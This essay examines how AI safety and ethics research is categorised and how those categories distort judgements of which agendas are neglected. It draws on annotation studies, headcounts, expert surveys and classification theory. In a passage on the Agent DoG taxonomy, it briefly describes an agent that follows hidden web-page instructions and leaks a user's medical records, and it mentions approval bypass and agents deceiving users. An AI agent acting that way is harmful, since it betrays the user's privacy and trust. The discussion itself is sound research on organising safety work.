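Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested what happens when the annotator stays the same but the available categories change. Their dataset had 3,555 papers, 1,775 on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. They built a taxonomy for each field and refined the narrow categories over three rounds. The ethics taxonomy had 60 kinds of risk and 79 ways of reducing risk, and the safety taxonomy had 56 kinds of risk and 70 ways of reducing it.

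One of the two then annotated every paper twice, first with only the taxonomy of its own field and then with both taxonomies combined. Each paper could have up to three narrow categories. The annotator saw only titles and abstracts, in random order, with the list of categories reshuffled for every paper.

The separate taxonomies couldn't reveal overlap between the fields, because an ethics paper could receive only ethics categories. With the combined taxonomy, papers from each field received categories from the other. Both fields turned out to study unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, changes in data and malicious use, including jailbreaks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh thought the most striking overlap in ways of reducing risk was in learning human values and preferences.

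The overlap was substantial even among papers that engaged little with the other field. The language model scored about 95% of papers low on both engagement with the other field and integration of the two. In this group, 17% of the categories given to ethics papers came from the safety taxonomy, and 28% of those given to safety papers came from the ethics taxonomy.

Papers in the same category can still have different aims, because a classification by topic groups critics with the people they criticise. The figures were even higher for papers that confronted the other field without trying to combine the two, at 30% for ethics papers and 57% for safety papers.

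Some of the overlap may also come from duplicate categories. The ethics taxonomy includes "Jailbreaking and cyberattacks", and the safety taxonomy includes "Jailbreaking". If an annotator gave a safety paper on jailbreaks the ethics label, the paper would count as crossing between fields, even though the two labels cover nearly the same topic. The duplicates also show that someone using only one taxonomy would miss one of the places where a topic is listed. Machine unlearning, for example, is under data governance and privacy in the ethics taxonomy and under control and containment in the safety taxonomy.

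The main limitation is that one person did all of this annotation, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they didn't compare it with an independent judgement. Shuffling the lists prevents an option from being favoured because it always comes first, but it can't correct for one person's habits of interpretation. The annotator had also helped to design the categories and was arguing for more work across the two fields. An overlap between the fields on these topics is plausible because the two lists contain such similar entries, but the exact percentages are less certain.

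### What moves and what stays together

Interpretability's placement varies the most. Counting only first entries, the features project shares a category with six of the other seven projects in at least one of the six schemes. The placement varies in the larger studies too. *Whose Safety?* put explainability papers in all four of its classes, with fewer than half in any one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety taxonomy puts a lack of interpretability under "Lack of monitoring", while their ethics taxonomy puts missing or unhelpful explanations under "Automation, access, and environmental harms", so a reader comparing only these broad headings would have no reason to connect the two.

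The projects grouped with jailbreak defence also change often between schemes. No other project shares its category in the triad or the hazard categories. Sorting by threat puts it with the weapon test and data filtering, sorting by technique puts it with data filtering and the reward model, and sorting by stage puts it with cooperation. The grouping with cooperation is mostly an accident, because the two projects have little in common except that attackers and other AI systems both appear when a model is in use.

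The reward model and debate share a category in five of the six schemes, more than any other pair. Only the technique scheme separates them, and even there debate's second entry would put them together. They usually stay together because they are alike in several ways, including that both give a model better feedback during training and both are mainly meant to prevent misalignment. A pair that is alike in only one way separates when a scheme divides by something else. For example, the weapon test and data filtering could both help stop a model from assisting a weapon builder. The threat and hazard schemes keep them together, which suits someone planning defences against weapons. Designing a test and cleaning a dataset are different jobs, so the technique and lifecycle schemes, which separate them, suit someone hiring staff.

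Agent theory and cooperation are grouped with few other projects, but this is less informative because several schemes have no good place for them. Agent theory fits well only under technique, and its apparent closeness to the reward model and debate in three other schemes depends entirely on forced placements. Cooperation shares a category with another project only in the lifecycle column, where its placement is also forced. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar gap between ethics and safety. Only six of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined the two dealt with the theme that making each AI system safe doesn't ensure that a group of them is safe.

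## How categories make an agenda look neglected

How neglected a theme looks depends partly on how broadly it is defined. If only six of 163 papers match a theme, a funder might reasonably pay for more work on it. A narrower definition would have matched fewer papers, even though researchers had done just as much work.

*Neglectedness* is how little money or labour a problem receives relative to its importance, but people also use the word in other ways. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) gives three definitions: that more resources would lead to more promising work, that one cares about the problem much more than society does, or that few people or dollars go to it now. The last is the easiest to measure and the most sensitive to categories, because part of an area can't have more people than the whole.

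Calling something neglected also implies a comparison. A contributor to the discussion of *Everything is neglected* favours comparing areas that the same donor might realistically fund, such as food systems and clean energy within climate work.

### Why funders divide importance by resources

Funders look for neglected areas because they expect diminishing returns, meaning that early money pays for the easiest progress. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that a field with many different problems tends to have *logarithmic* returns, so each doubling of its resources produces about the same benefit.

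Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million each. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each group yields about the same benefit as the one before it, for ten times the money. The argument also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

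If an area has importance I and resources R, the value of its research is then:

V(R) = I × ln R

The marginal value of money is the slope of this curve, dV/dR = I ÷ R. Among equally tractable areas, the next dollar therefore does the most good where the ratio of importance to resources is highest.

### Splitting one area into five

Suppose research on model transparency has an importance of 100 units and receives $50 million a year. Dividing importance by funding gives 100 ÷ 50 = 2 units for each extra $1 million. Someone then divides the area into five agendas that receive $10 million each.

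| | Importance | Money | Importance per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area | 100 | $50 million | 2 |
| Each agenda, importance divided | 20 | $10 million | 2 |
| Each agenda, importance not divided | 100 | $10 million | 10 |

The ratio stays at 2 if the funder divides the importance as well as the money. But if the funder still judges each agenda to be as important as the whole area, each looks five times as urgent as the area did, even though the funding hasn't changed.

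The agendas don't have to be the same size for the correct calculation to work. If agenda i has importance Iᵢ and resources Rᵢ, the average ratio, weighted by resources, is:

Σᵢ (Rᵢ ÷ R) × (Iᵢ ÷ Rᵢ) = (Σᵢ Iᵢ) ÷ R

This equals I ÷ R whenever the agendas' importance adds up to I.

The mistake is easy to make because people usually judge the importance of the whole problem but count only the money spent on one approach. If the five agendas are alternative ways to detect deception, success in any one might solve the whole problem, so it is reasonable to score each at 100. But the other $40 million is already being spent on the same problem, so if the approaches are about equally promising, the funder should divide 100 by 50, not by 10.

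The agendas might instead all be necessary, as in a scheme that divides a problem into parts. Solving one part then helps only if the other four succeed, so it deserves a score near 100 only when they are nearly certain to, even though failure in any one part would lose everything. If each of the other four has an independent 50% chance, all four succeed 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time, so solving the remaining part is worth about 6 units. If each has a 90% chance, it is worth about 66.

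The size of the error depends on how quickly returns diminish. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modeled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, as diminishing more slowly. In both models, the value of extra money is proportional to I ÷ R^η, so counting the full importance for each of five equal parts inflates each part's urgency by a factor of 5^η. That factor is 5 for logarithmic returns (η = 1) and about 1.8 for the GiveWell model (η = 0.375).

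*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* questions whether altruistic work has diminishing returns at all. If a new agenda needs several people before it produces anything useful, adding one person to an empty area may achieve less than adding one to an existing team.

Very narrow categories also weaken the case for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt's argument depends on an area having many problems of varying difficulty, and he warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. A category that contains one recent idea and two researchers may not have enough problems for the argument to apply. If nobody had put any resources into an idea, I ÷ R would be infinite, even for a bad idea.

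### A headcount of 604 people

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that do technical AI safety research and assigns each to one category. It also estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each has, so that two half-time workers count as one. Leaving out three organisations that had closed, the rows add up as follows:

| Category | Organisations | FTEs |
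|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 190 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evals | 3 | 100 |
| Language-model safety | 14 | 82 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 3 | 29 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 |
| AI control | 2 | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 |
| Interdisciplinary | 2 | 10 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Seven smaller categories | 7 | 20 |
| **Total** | **66** | **604** |

The first version listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. It had 210 people under "miscellaneous", or 34% of a stated total of 620, although the rows added up to 624. A reader noticed the duplicate, and the corrected table has one row with 30 FTEs, which reduces the miscellaneous share to 31%. McAleese also names language-model safety among the three largest categories by both organisations and staff, but evals has more staff.

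Reclassifying one organisation can change the ranking. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are counted under interpretability, although the company also does other safety research. Counting them under language-model safety instead would raise that category from 82 FTEs to 122 and reduce interpretability from 122 to 82.

Small categories are even more sensitive to how categories are drawn. Agent foundations has 8 FTEs, fewer than AI control or multi-agent alignment. Merging it with "theoretical AI safety research", which has 4, and "provably safe AI", which has 1, gives 13, more than either of those two. The merger is debatable, but no more so than keeping a separate category with one FTE.

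Some conclusions hold despite these changes. In the original categories, interpretability has about 15 times as many people as agent foundations. Moving Anthropic out and merging the three theoretical categories reduces the ratio to about 6. The exact ratio means little, but a funder could still fairly conclude that far more people work on interpretability.

Most of the uncertainty comes from assigning each organisation's whole staff to one category. The 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute all count under evals, although the institute also has an alignment team. Google DeepMind's 30 people all count under miscellaneous. Monitoring models' written reasoning is counted as 4 full-time equivalents because only one organisation is listed under it, even though people elsewhere work on it too.

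McAleese estimated the number of technical FTEs at each organisation by looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then making what he calls an intuitive guess. Readers objected that the list leaves out many academics and others who work on safety outside safety organisations. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. That correction alone would raise the total for reinforcement-learning safety from 29 to 37.

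Another reader noticed that McAleese's new estimates for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and suggested that the current count might also be 50–100% too low. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations and now assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. That assumption could explain some of the revision. An equal undercount in every category wouldn't affect comparisons between them, but the academics missing from the count probably aren't spread evenly.

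### Scoring neglect without counting people

Critch had spent two years working on a research agenda about existential risks from AI when he scored ten research areas for neglect in 2020. He defined neglect by how much technical progress an area had made relative to how much he thought it needed. He also scored how much each area would help reduce existential risk. All the scores are out of 10, and those for 2030 are forecasts.

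| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
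| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch's definition avoids much of the splitting problem. Dividing interpretability into five parts leaves fewer people in each, but doesn't by itself reduce the progress each part has made relative to its needs. However, both progress and needs are matters of opinion, and Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective".

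Agent foundations had the highest neglect score in 2020 but a helpfulness score of only 3. Its small headcount five years later is consistent with Critch's forecast that it would remain neglected, but his scores wouldn't make it the best area to fund, because accountability scored nearly as high on neglect and much higher on helpfulness. Robustness scored low on both measures. Critch considered it less neglected because companies must make their systems robust to sell AI products. He considered it unhelpful partly because he expected progress to be used mostly to release more AI products faster.

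### Asking 53 experts about 105 areas

The expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues shows another effect of fine categories. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part. They chose from 20 broad categories and rated the smaller areas within them. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving an area's main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

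The 546 assessments were spread over 105 areas, so many areas had few ratings. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 that had two or fewer ratings for either question, including every area under fairness, ethics, privacy, accountability and systems other than language models. They also dropped tests of whether AI systems can automate AI research. These areas are missing because too few people rated them, not because of their merit.

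The top-ranked area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability, and scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. If a fourth person had given it 3 for importance, its score would have been 19.13, and it would have tied for fourth place. The sixth-ranked area, detecting hidden capabilities, had 16 ratings for each question. One more importance rating of 3 would have lowered its score by only 0.34 and moved it to eighth.

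Finer categories make such accidents more likely at the top of a ranking, for two reasons. Each area gets fewer ratings, so its average is noisier, and there are more areas, so one of them is more likely to be very lucky. Suppose researchers collect 400 ratings of areas that are all equally promising, with a true average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1 between individual ratings. The standard deviation of an average of n ratings is 1 ÷ √n. Treating the averages as normally distributed gives:

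| Areas | Ratings per area | Standard deviation of each average | Expected score of the top area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.22 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.50 | 4.8 |

In both cases the true score of the top area is 3.5. Noise should also push areas with few ratings to the bottom, and the three lowest-ranked areas in the survey had three ratings each. These areas cover theoretical questions about deep learning that may well be less urgent, but three ratings are too few to show how much less. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

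The importance scores would also be easy to misuse when calculating neglectedness. Of the 76 ranked areas, 40 had an average importance of at least 4, which corresponds to "agree". These answers are reasonable, because solving any one of many problems could significantly reduce a risk. But the question doesn't require the scores for smaller areas to add up to the importance of a broader one, so dividing each score by the area's own budget would repeat the splitting error. O'Brien and colleagues don't divide the scores this way. Their tractability question asks about *additional* money, which lets experts take existing funding into account.

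### How grouping affects judgement

People may give more to a subject when a list divides it into more parts, even if they don't calculate a ratio. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*, meaning that judgements and allocations tend to change when the same options are grouped differently. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found it in several kinds of decision.

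In one experiment, people divided hypothetical donations among one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund received 21% on average when all five funds appeared in a single list, and 55% when the four local funds appeared under a "local" heading. These figures are close to an even split among five funds (20%) and between two groups (50%).

In another experiment, researchers asked graduate students to divide a university's financial aid among six income brackets. The first version had five brackets up to $75,000 and one above, and the second had one bracket up to $75,000 and five above. The students gave families earning up to $75,000 about 96% of the money in the first version and 48% in the second. An even split across brackets would have given these families 83% and 17%, so the students favoured poorer families in both versions, but the brackets still had a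 large effect.

Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 121 people at another university and got 94.7% and 49.4% (*Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*). They then showed both sets of brackets to 98 more people, who each used the last digit of their student number to pick a set. The effect remained clear even though these participants could see that the brackets were arbitrary.

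Categories affect estimates of probability in a similar way. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people's estimates leaned towards giving every event on a list the same probability. Fox and Clemen attribute this to people starting with equal probabilities and then adjusting them too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

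In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues studied a related problem with *fault trees*, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. When someone removes branches from a tree, people tend to move too little probability to "all other causes". One explanation is that named causes come to mind more easily, but Fox and Clemen argue that this can't fully account for partition dependence. If people judge AI threats the same way, they will underestimate any threat that a scheme leaves in its residual category.

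The effect on probabilities has replicated fairly well. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes a replication by Ding and Feldman with 603 Americans. Of 11 estimated effects, one matched the original, seven were in the same direction but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

The effect has replicated less well for simple choices between physically separated options. In one of the 2005 experiments, the way bowls of sweets were arranged appeared to affect people's choices. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments, including one that closely followed the original method, with 300 people in total. They found no such effect in adults and no clear evidence of one in children.

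Williams, Zax and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior*, also found no effect in adults, in an allocation task. Participants divided 12 food tokens among three boxes, two for one kind of animal each and one shared by two kinds. An even split between boxes would put 8 tokens in the two single-animal boxes between them, and an even split between animals would put 6 there. Adults put in 6.16 on average, which wasn't significantly more than 6, possibly because they could easily work out a fair division between the animals. With only five tokens, children favoured the single-animal boxes, but adults again did not.

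None of these studies tested research funders, and the closest comparison is company managers. In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) found from company records that firms tend to divide investment too evenly between their business units. Politics between divisions could explain this in real firms, so the researchers also asked experienced managers to divide money within an imaginary firm. The managers' allocations still changed with how the firm was divided into units.

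Funders could be less susceptible, since Fox and colleagues found weaker effects in people with relevant experience or strong preferences. A funder who compares individual proposals on expected results also has a clearer rule than one who divides a budget between headings. But Fox and Clemen's results show that expertise doesn't fully protect against the effect. Williams and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which doctors chose aggressive treatments more often when a menu listed them separately than when it grouped them together.

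Categories could affect how much funding a subject receives. In Open Philanthropy's request for proposals, model transparency is one of five clusters but contains seven of the 21 research areas. Splitting the planned $40 million evenly between clusters would give transparency $8 million, while splitting it evenly between areas would give it $13.3 million. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy did either, but someone who leaned towards an even split between areas would favour subjects with longer lists.

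### When finer categories are right

None of this means funders should prefer broad categories, which can hide differences that only finer ones show. The world spends a great deal on animals, for example, but money for dog shelters doesn't help shrimp.

Suppose the transparency area with $50 million and an importance of 100 contains two agendas of equal importance. One receives $45 million and the other $5 million:

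| | Importance | Money | Importance per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large agenda | 50 | $45 million | 1.1 |
| Small agenda | 50 | $5 million | 10 |
| Whole area | 100 | $50 million | 2 |

The small agenda has a ratio of 10, the same as each agenda in the mistaken calculation, but this time the gap is real because the agendas' importance adds up to the importance of the area. Extra money would do about nine times as much good in the small agenda as in the large one, and a funder who looked only at the whole area would miss this.

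Critch's scores contain a similar case. In 2020, he gave fairness a neglect score of 3 and accountability a score of 7. A combined category might have scored about 5, which would have hidden that one subject was much more neglected than the other.

Fine categories can also show what kind of funding an area needs. In the expert survey, two areas of cybersecurity scored highly for importance, but measuring cyber threats from advanced AI scored 4.25 for tractability, while controlling access to models scored only 2.75. An average for cybersecurity would have hidden this difference. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger and longer programmes for important problems that $10 million wouldn't do much to solve.

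A broad category can make the agendas inside it look more neglected than they are. McAleese says the miscellaneous category mostly covers empirical work, including scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and jailbreaks. None of these has its own row, so a reader looking for scalable oversight would find no number and might wrongly conclude that almost nobody works on it.

### Checks a reader can run

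A simple way to test a claim of neglect is to merge the category with its nearest neighbours and rank again. In the expert survey, cybersecurity ranks above hardware and infrastructure security if each category is judged by its best area, with promise scores of 18.06 and 15.67. Averaging all the ranked areas in each category reverses the order, with about 12.8 for cybersecurity and 13.4 for hardware. A funder who can choose individual projects may reasonably care more about the best area. But cybersecurity's best area had only four ratings for each question, so the reversal is a good reason to ask more experts before relying on its score.

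It helps to score the importance of a broad area before dividing it. The rater can then distribute, say, 100 points among its parts. If the parts seem to need 300 points, they probably overlap, and the rater should ask which of them are different ways to solve the same problem. Money spent on any of these approaches should then count towards that problem's resources.

For counts of people or papers, a different test is to move the largest doubtful item to its next most plausible category. In McAleese's table that item might be Anthropic, which is large enough that moving it would swap the totals of two categories. For surveys with few answers, the equivalent test is to add or remove one rating and see how far an area moves.

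If the residual category is large, an agenda's count could be much too low. If a tenth of the 190 people under "miscellaneous" in McAleese's table worked on monitoring models' written reasoning, that agenda would have 23 FTEs instead of 4. A funder would need to find out what those 190 people do before calling the agenda neglected.

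## Lessons from classification theory for a young field

A funder can check whether a claim that a research area is neglected still holds under different categories. Whether anyone could draw better categories depends partly on whether AI safety research has natural divisions.

### Are there natural categories?

A *natural kind* is a group that reflects the structure of the world rather than people's interests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* traces the idea to Plato's metaphor of "carving nature at its joints". Chemical elements are the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains that a chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, so no atom can fall between the two. A chemist who knows that a substance is chlorine can also predict many of its other properties. White objects share a color, but they don't form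 a natural kind. The category "culinary vegetables" is neither arbitrary nor natural, because it reflects what cooks want.

People group AI safety research together because they hope it will prevent harm, much as cooks group vegetables by how they are used. The same method can also serve other purposes. For example, a probe of a model's internal activity could detect deception or spam. There is little reason to expect one correct way to divide such a field.

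The failures researchers study are more likely to form natural kinds. If the same mechanism caused most cases of goal misgeneralisation, for example, understanding one case would help researchers predict others. But a category could also turn out to combine different things, as the name "jade" covers two minerals. "Emergent misalignment" may cover both misalignment and a general loss of capability. Experiments could settle this, and finding two phenomena would be a good reason to redraw the category.

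The philosopher John Dupré defends *promiscuous realism*, the view that there are countless real ways to divide the world and that several can be equally legitimate. Gardeners count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, although neither belongs to the botanical genus *Lilium*. The gardeners' grouping and the botanists' grouping both reflect real similarities, and neither has to replace the other. Dupré distinguishes this view from *conventionalism*, which holds that people create the boundaries.

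Dupré's view fits a field with a practical aim fairly well. Someone planning defences needs to know which threat a project addresses, while a student looking for colleagues needs to know its technique. But some schemes are still better than others. Hjørland, in *Facet analysis*, quotes a test from John Stuart Mill, who complained that Linnaeus had grouped plants by their numbers of stamens and pistils. Botanists could say little else about all the plants in such a group. By the same test, "black-box safety" is a weak category, because a reader learns little from it except that researchers didn't examine a model's internals. "Sparse coding" is better, since it also suggests which tools the researchers used and which earlier papers they built on.

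### Ranganathan's building blocks

One scheme can combine several legitimate ways of dividing the field. S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician who became a librarian, worked out how to do this for books. Traditional library schemes list every class in advance. Such a scheme would need 10 × 20 × 10 = 2,000 classes to cover 10 branches of mathematics in 20 countries and 10 periods. Ranganathan would list only the 40 branches, countries and periods, and a librarian would combine them as needed. According to Hjørland, part of his inspiration was Meccano, a construction toy he saw in a London shop in 1924.

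Ranganathan proposed five facets for all subjects: personality (roughly, the main thing under study), matter, energy (a process or action), space and time. Others later used more, including Brian Vickery, a British classification researcher, who proposed 13 for science and technology. The basic idea had a precedent in the index that Otto Kaiser built from things, processes and countries at the end of the nineteenth century, as Hudon notes in *Facet*.

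Brown and Young's maze study, which could go under robustness, alignment or evaluation, is easier to describe with four facets:

| Facet | Question | Answer for the maze study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | What harm might the work help to prevent? | Misalignment |
| Technique | What did the researchers do? | Behavioural experiments on reinforcement-learning agents |
| Stage | Which stage do the findings concern? | Training |
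| Target case | Does the work concern typical or worst behaviour? | Average case |

The last two answers depend on how precisely the scheme defines its questions. If the question were when the researchers acted, the stage would be "testing". Brown and Young looked for preferences that held across many agents and mazes, so the target case is average in both respects. Someone who searches for either misalignment or experiments on reinforcement learning will now find the study.

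Facets suit a young field partly because nobody needs complete knowledge of the material before starting, an advantage Kwasnik (1999) lists in *The role of classification in knowledge representation*. A new combination of old elements already has a place in the scheme.

Hjørland objects that a new subject may not be a combination of old elements. Drawing on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific change, he argues that new theories can require new concepts, and so new classifications. For example, a faceted scheme from 2023 could have described the first experiments on emergent misalignment as work on misalignment that used fine-tuning. That description is correct, but it leaves out the discovery that narrow training can have broad effects. The scheme could not have separated the experiments from other fine-tuning studies until someone added a new term.

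### Three questions about an unsafe agent

*Agent DoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses independent dimensions to classify the risks of AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps. It objects to flat lists in which prompt injection and unauthorised access appear as equals. Prompt injection is a source of risk, whereas unauthorised access is a way for an agent to fail. A single incident can easily involve both. In place of a list, the paper proposes three questions:

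- **Where does the risk come from?** There are 8 categories, including malicious users, instructions hidden in web pages, and corrupted tools.
- **How does the agent fail?** There are 11, including flawed planning and acting without the user's confirmation.
- **What harm follows?** There are 10, including financial loss and damage to health.

Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends its user's medical records to a stranger. The source is indirect prompt injection, the failure is unauthorised disclosure of information, and the harm is a loss of privacy. If these are recorded separately, a developer can look for all incidents with the same source, whatever harm they caused.

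Some doubt about the answers remains even after the questions are separated. Unauthorised access is classed as a harm in the paper's introduction but as a way of failing in the next section. The dimensions also overlap in practice, because an agent that discloses private information will nearly always harm someone's privacy. One category of harm is residual, since it includes missed opportunities "not captured by other harm categories".

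The scheme's categories reflect its purpose, which is to help software monitor agents. Seven of the eight sources are outside the agent. The eighth combines hallucinations, flawed reasoning, choosing the wrong tool and misalignment with the task. An agent that deliberately deceives its user would therefore fall into the same source category as one that makes an honest mistake. That may be acceptable for a monitor that only has to stop both, but it would be a poor way to organise alignment research.

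*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) revised the scheme within months. It keeps the three questions but changes the categories below them to fit two newer settings. For OpenClaw, whose agents can remember things between sessions and take actions that need approval, it adds categories such as approval bypass. For Codex, a coding agent, it adds a category for destructive changes to a user's files. It argues that a separate taxonomy for each setting would make results impossible to compare, and that a fixed list of narrow categories would miss new risks.

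This compromise preserves comparisons between broad questions better than between narrow categories. *AgentDoG 1.5* also redefines some old categories without renaming them. For coding agents, unauthorised disclosure now covers passwords in files and logs as well as what an agent says in conversation. A higher count in that category could therefore come from the wider definition.

### What facets cost

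The most obvious drawback of using several facets is the extra labelling. Giving four labels to each of the roughly 800 links in the 2025 shallow review would take 3,200 decisions instead of 800. Each paper is also more likely to get a wrong label. If an annotator chooses the right label 90% of the time on each facet, and the errors are independent, all four labels will be right for only about 66% of papers (0.9⁴).

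When a scheme has several dimensions, many combinations of categories will be empty. The three dimensions in *Agent DoG* allow 8 × 11 × 10 = 880 combinations, but its main set of test cases has 497 unsafe examples, each with one main label per dimension. Even if every example had a different combination, 383 combinations (44%) would be empty. Some of these may be impossible and others may be serious dangers that nobody has tested, but the counts alone don't distinguish them.

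A faceted scheme also has no single page that a newcomer can read from top to bottom. A website can offer filters, but a printed survey has to put one facet first, and four facets can go in 24 orders. Librarians had the same problem because a book can stand in only one place on a shelf, and Ranganathan put the most concrete facet first. A survey of AI safety could reasonably start with threats if its readers are planners, or with techniques if they are students.

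### Building a taxonomy in rounds

Researchers still need a way to choose facets. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and found that 30 didn't explain how the researchers had made them. They then offered their own method.

Their definition of a taxonomy is a set of dimensions D₁, …, Dₙ, each with at least two characteristics. Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. Each dimension is therefore a partition, and the whole taxonomy is a set of facets. The method has four steps:

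1. Decide who will use the taxonomy and for what purpose. From this, choose a *meta-characteristic*, the most general feature from which all the others must follow. For someone comparing the power of computers, this might be the hardware and software that affect speed.
2. Choose the conditions for stopping.
3. Carry out a round. In an *empirical* round, researchers examine a sample of objects, note features that distinguish them, and group the features into dimensions. In a *conceptual* round, they think of dimensions first and then look for objects that fit.
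4. Check the stopping conditions, and do another round if any of them fails.

Some conditions are objective. The last round must not have added, merged or split any dimensions or characteristics, and every characteristic must apply to at least one object. Other conditions require judgement, such as whether the taxonomy is concise, detailed enough to separate the objects, comprehensive, easy to extend and useful for explaining something. Conciseness and detail can conflict, and researchers using the method must decide how to balance them.

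Nickerson and colleagues demonstrated this on mobile applications. They began with voice calls, messaging and television, and after six rounds had classified 15 applications along seven dimensions. They then looked for gaps that might suggest new products. For example, no application let a private group report information without a financial transaction, so they suggested one for older people to share news about their health with friends.

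An empty cell here is weak evidence of an opportunity. One of the seven dimensions has three characteristics and the other six have two, which gives 3 × 2⁶ = 192 cells. Fifteen applications can fill at most 15 of them, so at least 177 must be empty regardless of what users want.

### One round on AI safety research

Suppose the users are safety staff at an AI company who want to know which research they could apply to their own model. The meta-characteristic could then be how someone would use the research on a particular AI system. A first empirical round can use the eight projects from the earlier comparison of six schemes. These projects range from learning a reward model to cooperation between AI systems.

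Some of the projects change how a system behaves, while others give people information about it. They also differ in what the staff would need access to. These features suggest two dimensions:

| Project | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Changes behaviour | Training |
| Features | Gives information | Internal activity |
| Weapon test | Gives information | Inputs and outputs |
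| Debate | Changes behaviour | Training |
| Jailbreak defence, by filter | Changes behaviour | Inputs and outputs |
| Jailbreak defence, by training | Changes behaviour | Training |
| Agent theory | Neither | None |
| Data filtering | Changes behaviour | Training |
| Cooperation | Changes behaviour | Training |

The method needs another round, because this one added two dimensions and split jailbreak defence into two objects, a filter and a training method, which need different access. Eight projects are also too small a sample. Five of the nine rows have the same pair of answers, so the taxonomy doesn't yet distinguish data filtering from debate.

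The next round might be conceptual. Asking how many AI systems a method involves would separate cooperation from most other projects, and asking when the staff would act would separate data filtering from debate. The staff could then check whether these questions work for another sample of projects.

Threat is missing from the table because it doesn't follow from the meta-characteristic. That would be a serious omission for a funder worried about terrorism, who would need to start from a different purpose. The method makes such choices visible, but it can't be used to decide which purpose matters most.

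As one of their stopping conditions, Nickerson and colleagues tell researchers to remove any characteristic that has no objects. This rule suits a descriptive scheme but not one that decomposes a problem, where an empty category marks missing work.

Publishing a method doesn't ensure that researchers will use it carefully. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers applied Nickerson and colleagues' 2013 method inconsistently and needed more guidance on evaluating the results. Nickerson and colleagues had conceded that the surest test of a taxonomy is whether other people use it.

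### Where to put "other"

People who use a scheme will meet cases that its designers didn't expect. Bowker and Star describe how the International Classification of Diseases handles these with "not elsewhere classified" categories, which appear throughout the classification but never at the top level. A doctor who can't identify a patient's exact heart disease can still record that it is a heart disease, so only the specific type is left uncertain.

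The largest category in McAleese's headcount of AI safety researchers is a top-level "miscellaneous". Splitting it into categories such as "other oversight" and "other robustness" would tell readers more, even if the definitions of the main categories stayed the same. Some work would still fit under no heading, but the miscellaneous category would be much smaller.

Adding categories to a scheme doesn't always improve it. Bowker and Star cite a 1927 manual on joint causes of death with about 8,300 terms, which could be paired in 34 million ways. A complete guide would have needed 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Doctors have favourite causes of death, which vary by region, and autopsies often disagree with what they wrote. A long list of safety labels could similarly produce precise figures that mostly reflect which labels the annotators remembered.

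Work without a category can also go unnoticed. Hospitals used to include nursing in the price of a room, and nurses responded by classifying what they did. Their list began with 336 tasks and grew by more than 50 at nurses' suggestion. The designers knew that it could help managers monitor nurses or take tasks away from them. AI safety researchers might face a milder version of this trade-off, since giving their work a category makes the work easier to fund but also easier to judge by a count of papers.

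### When categories become infrastructure

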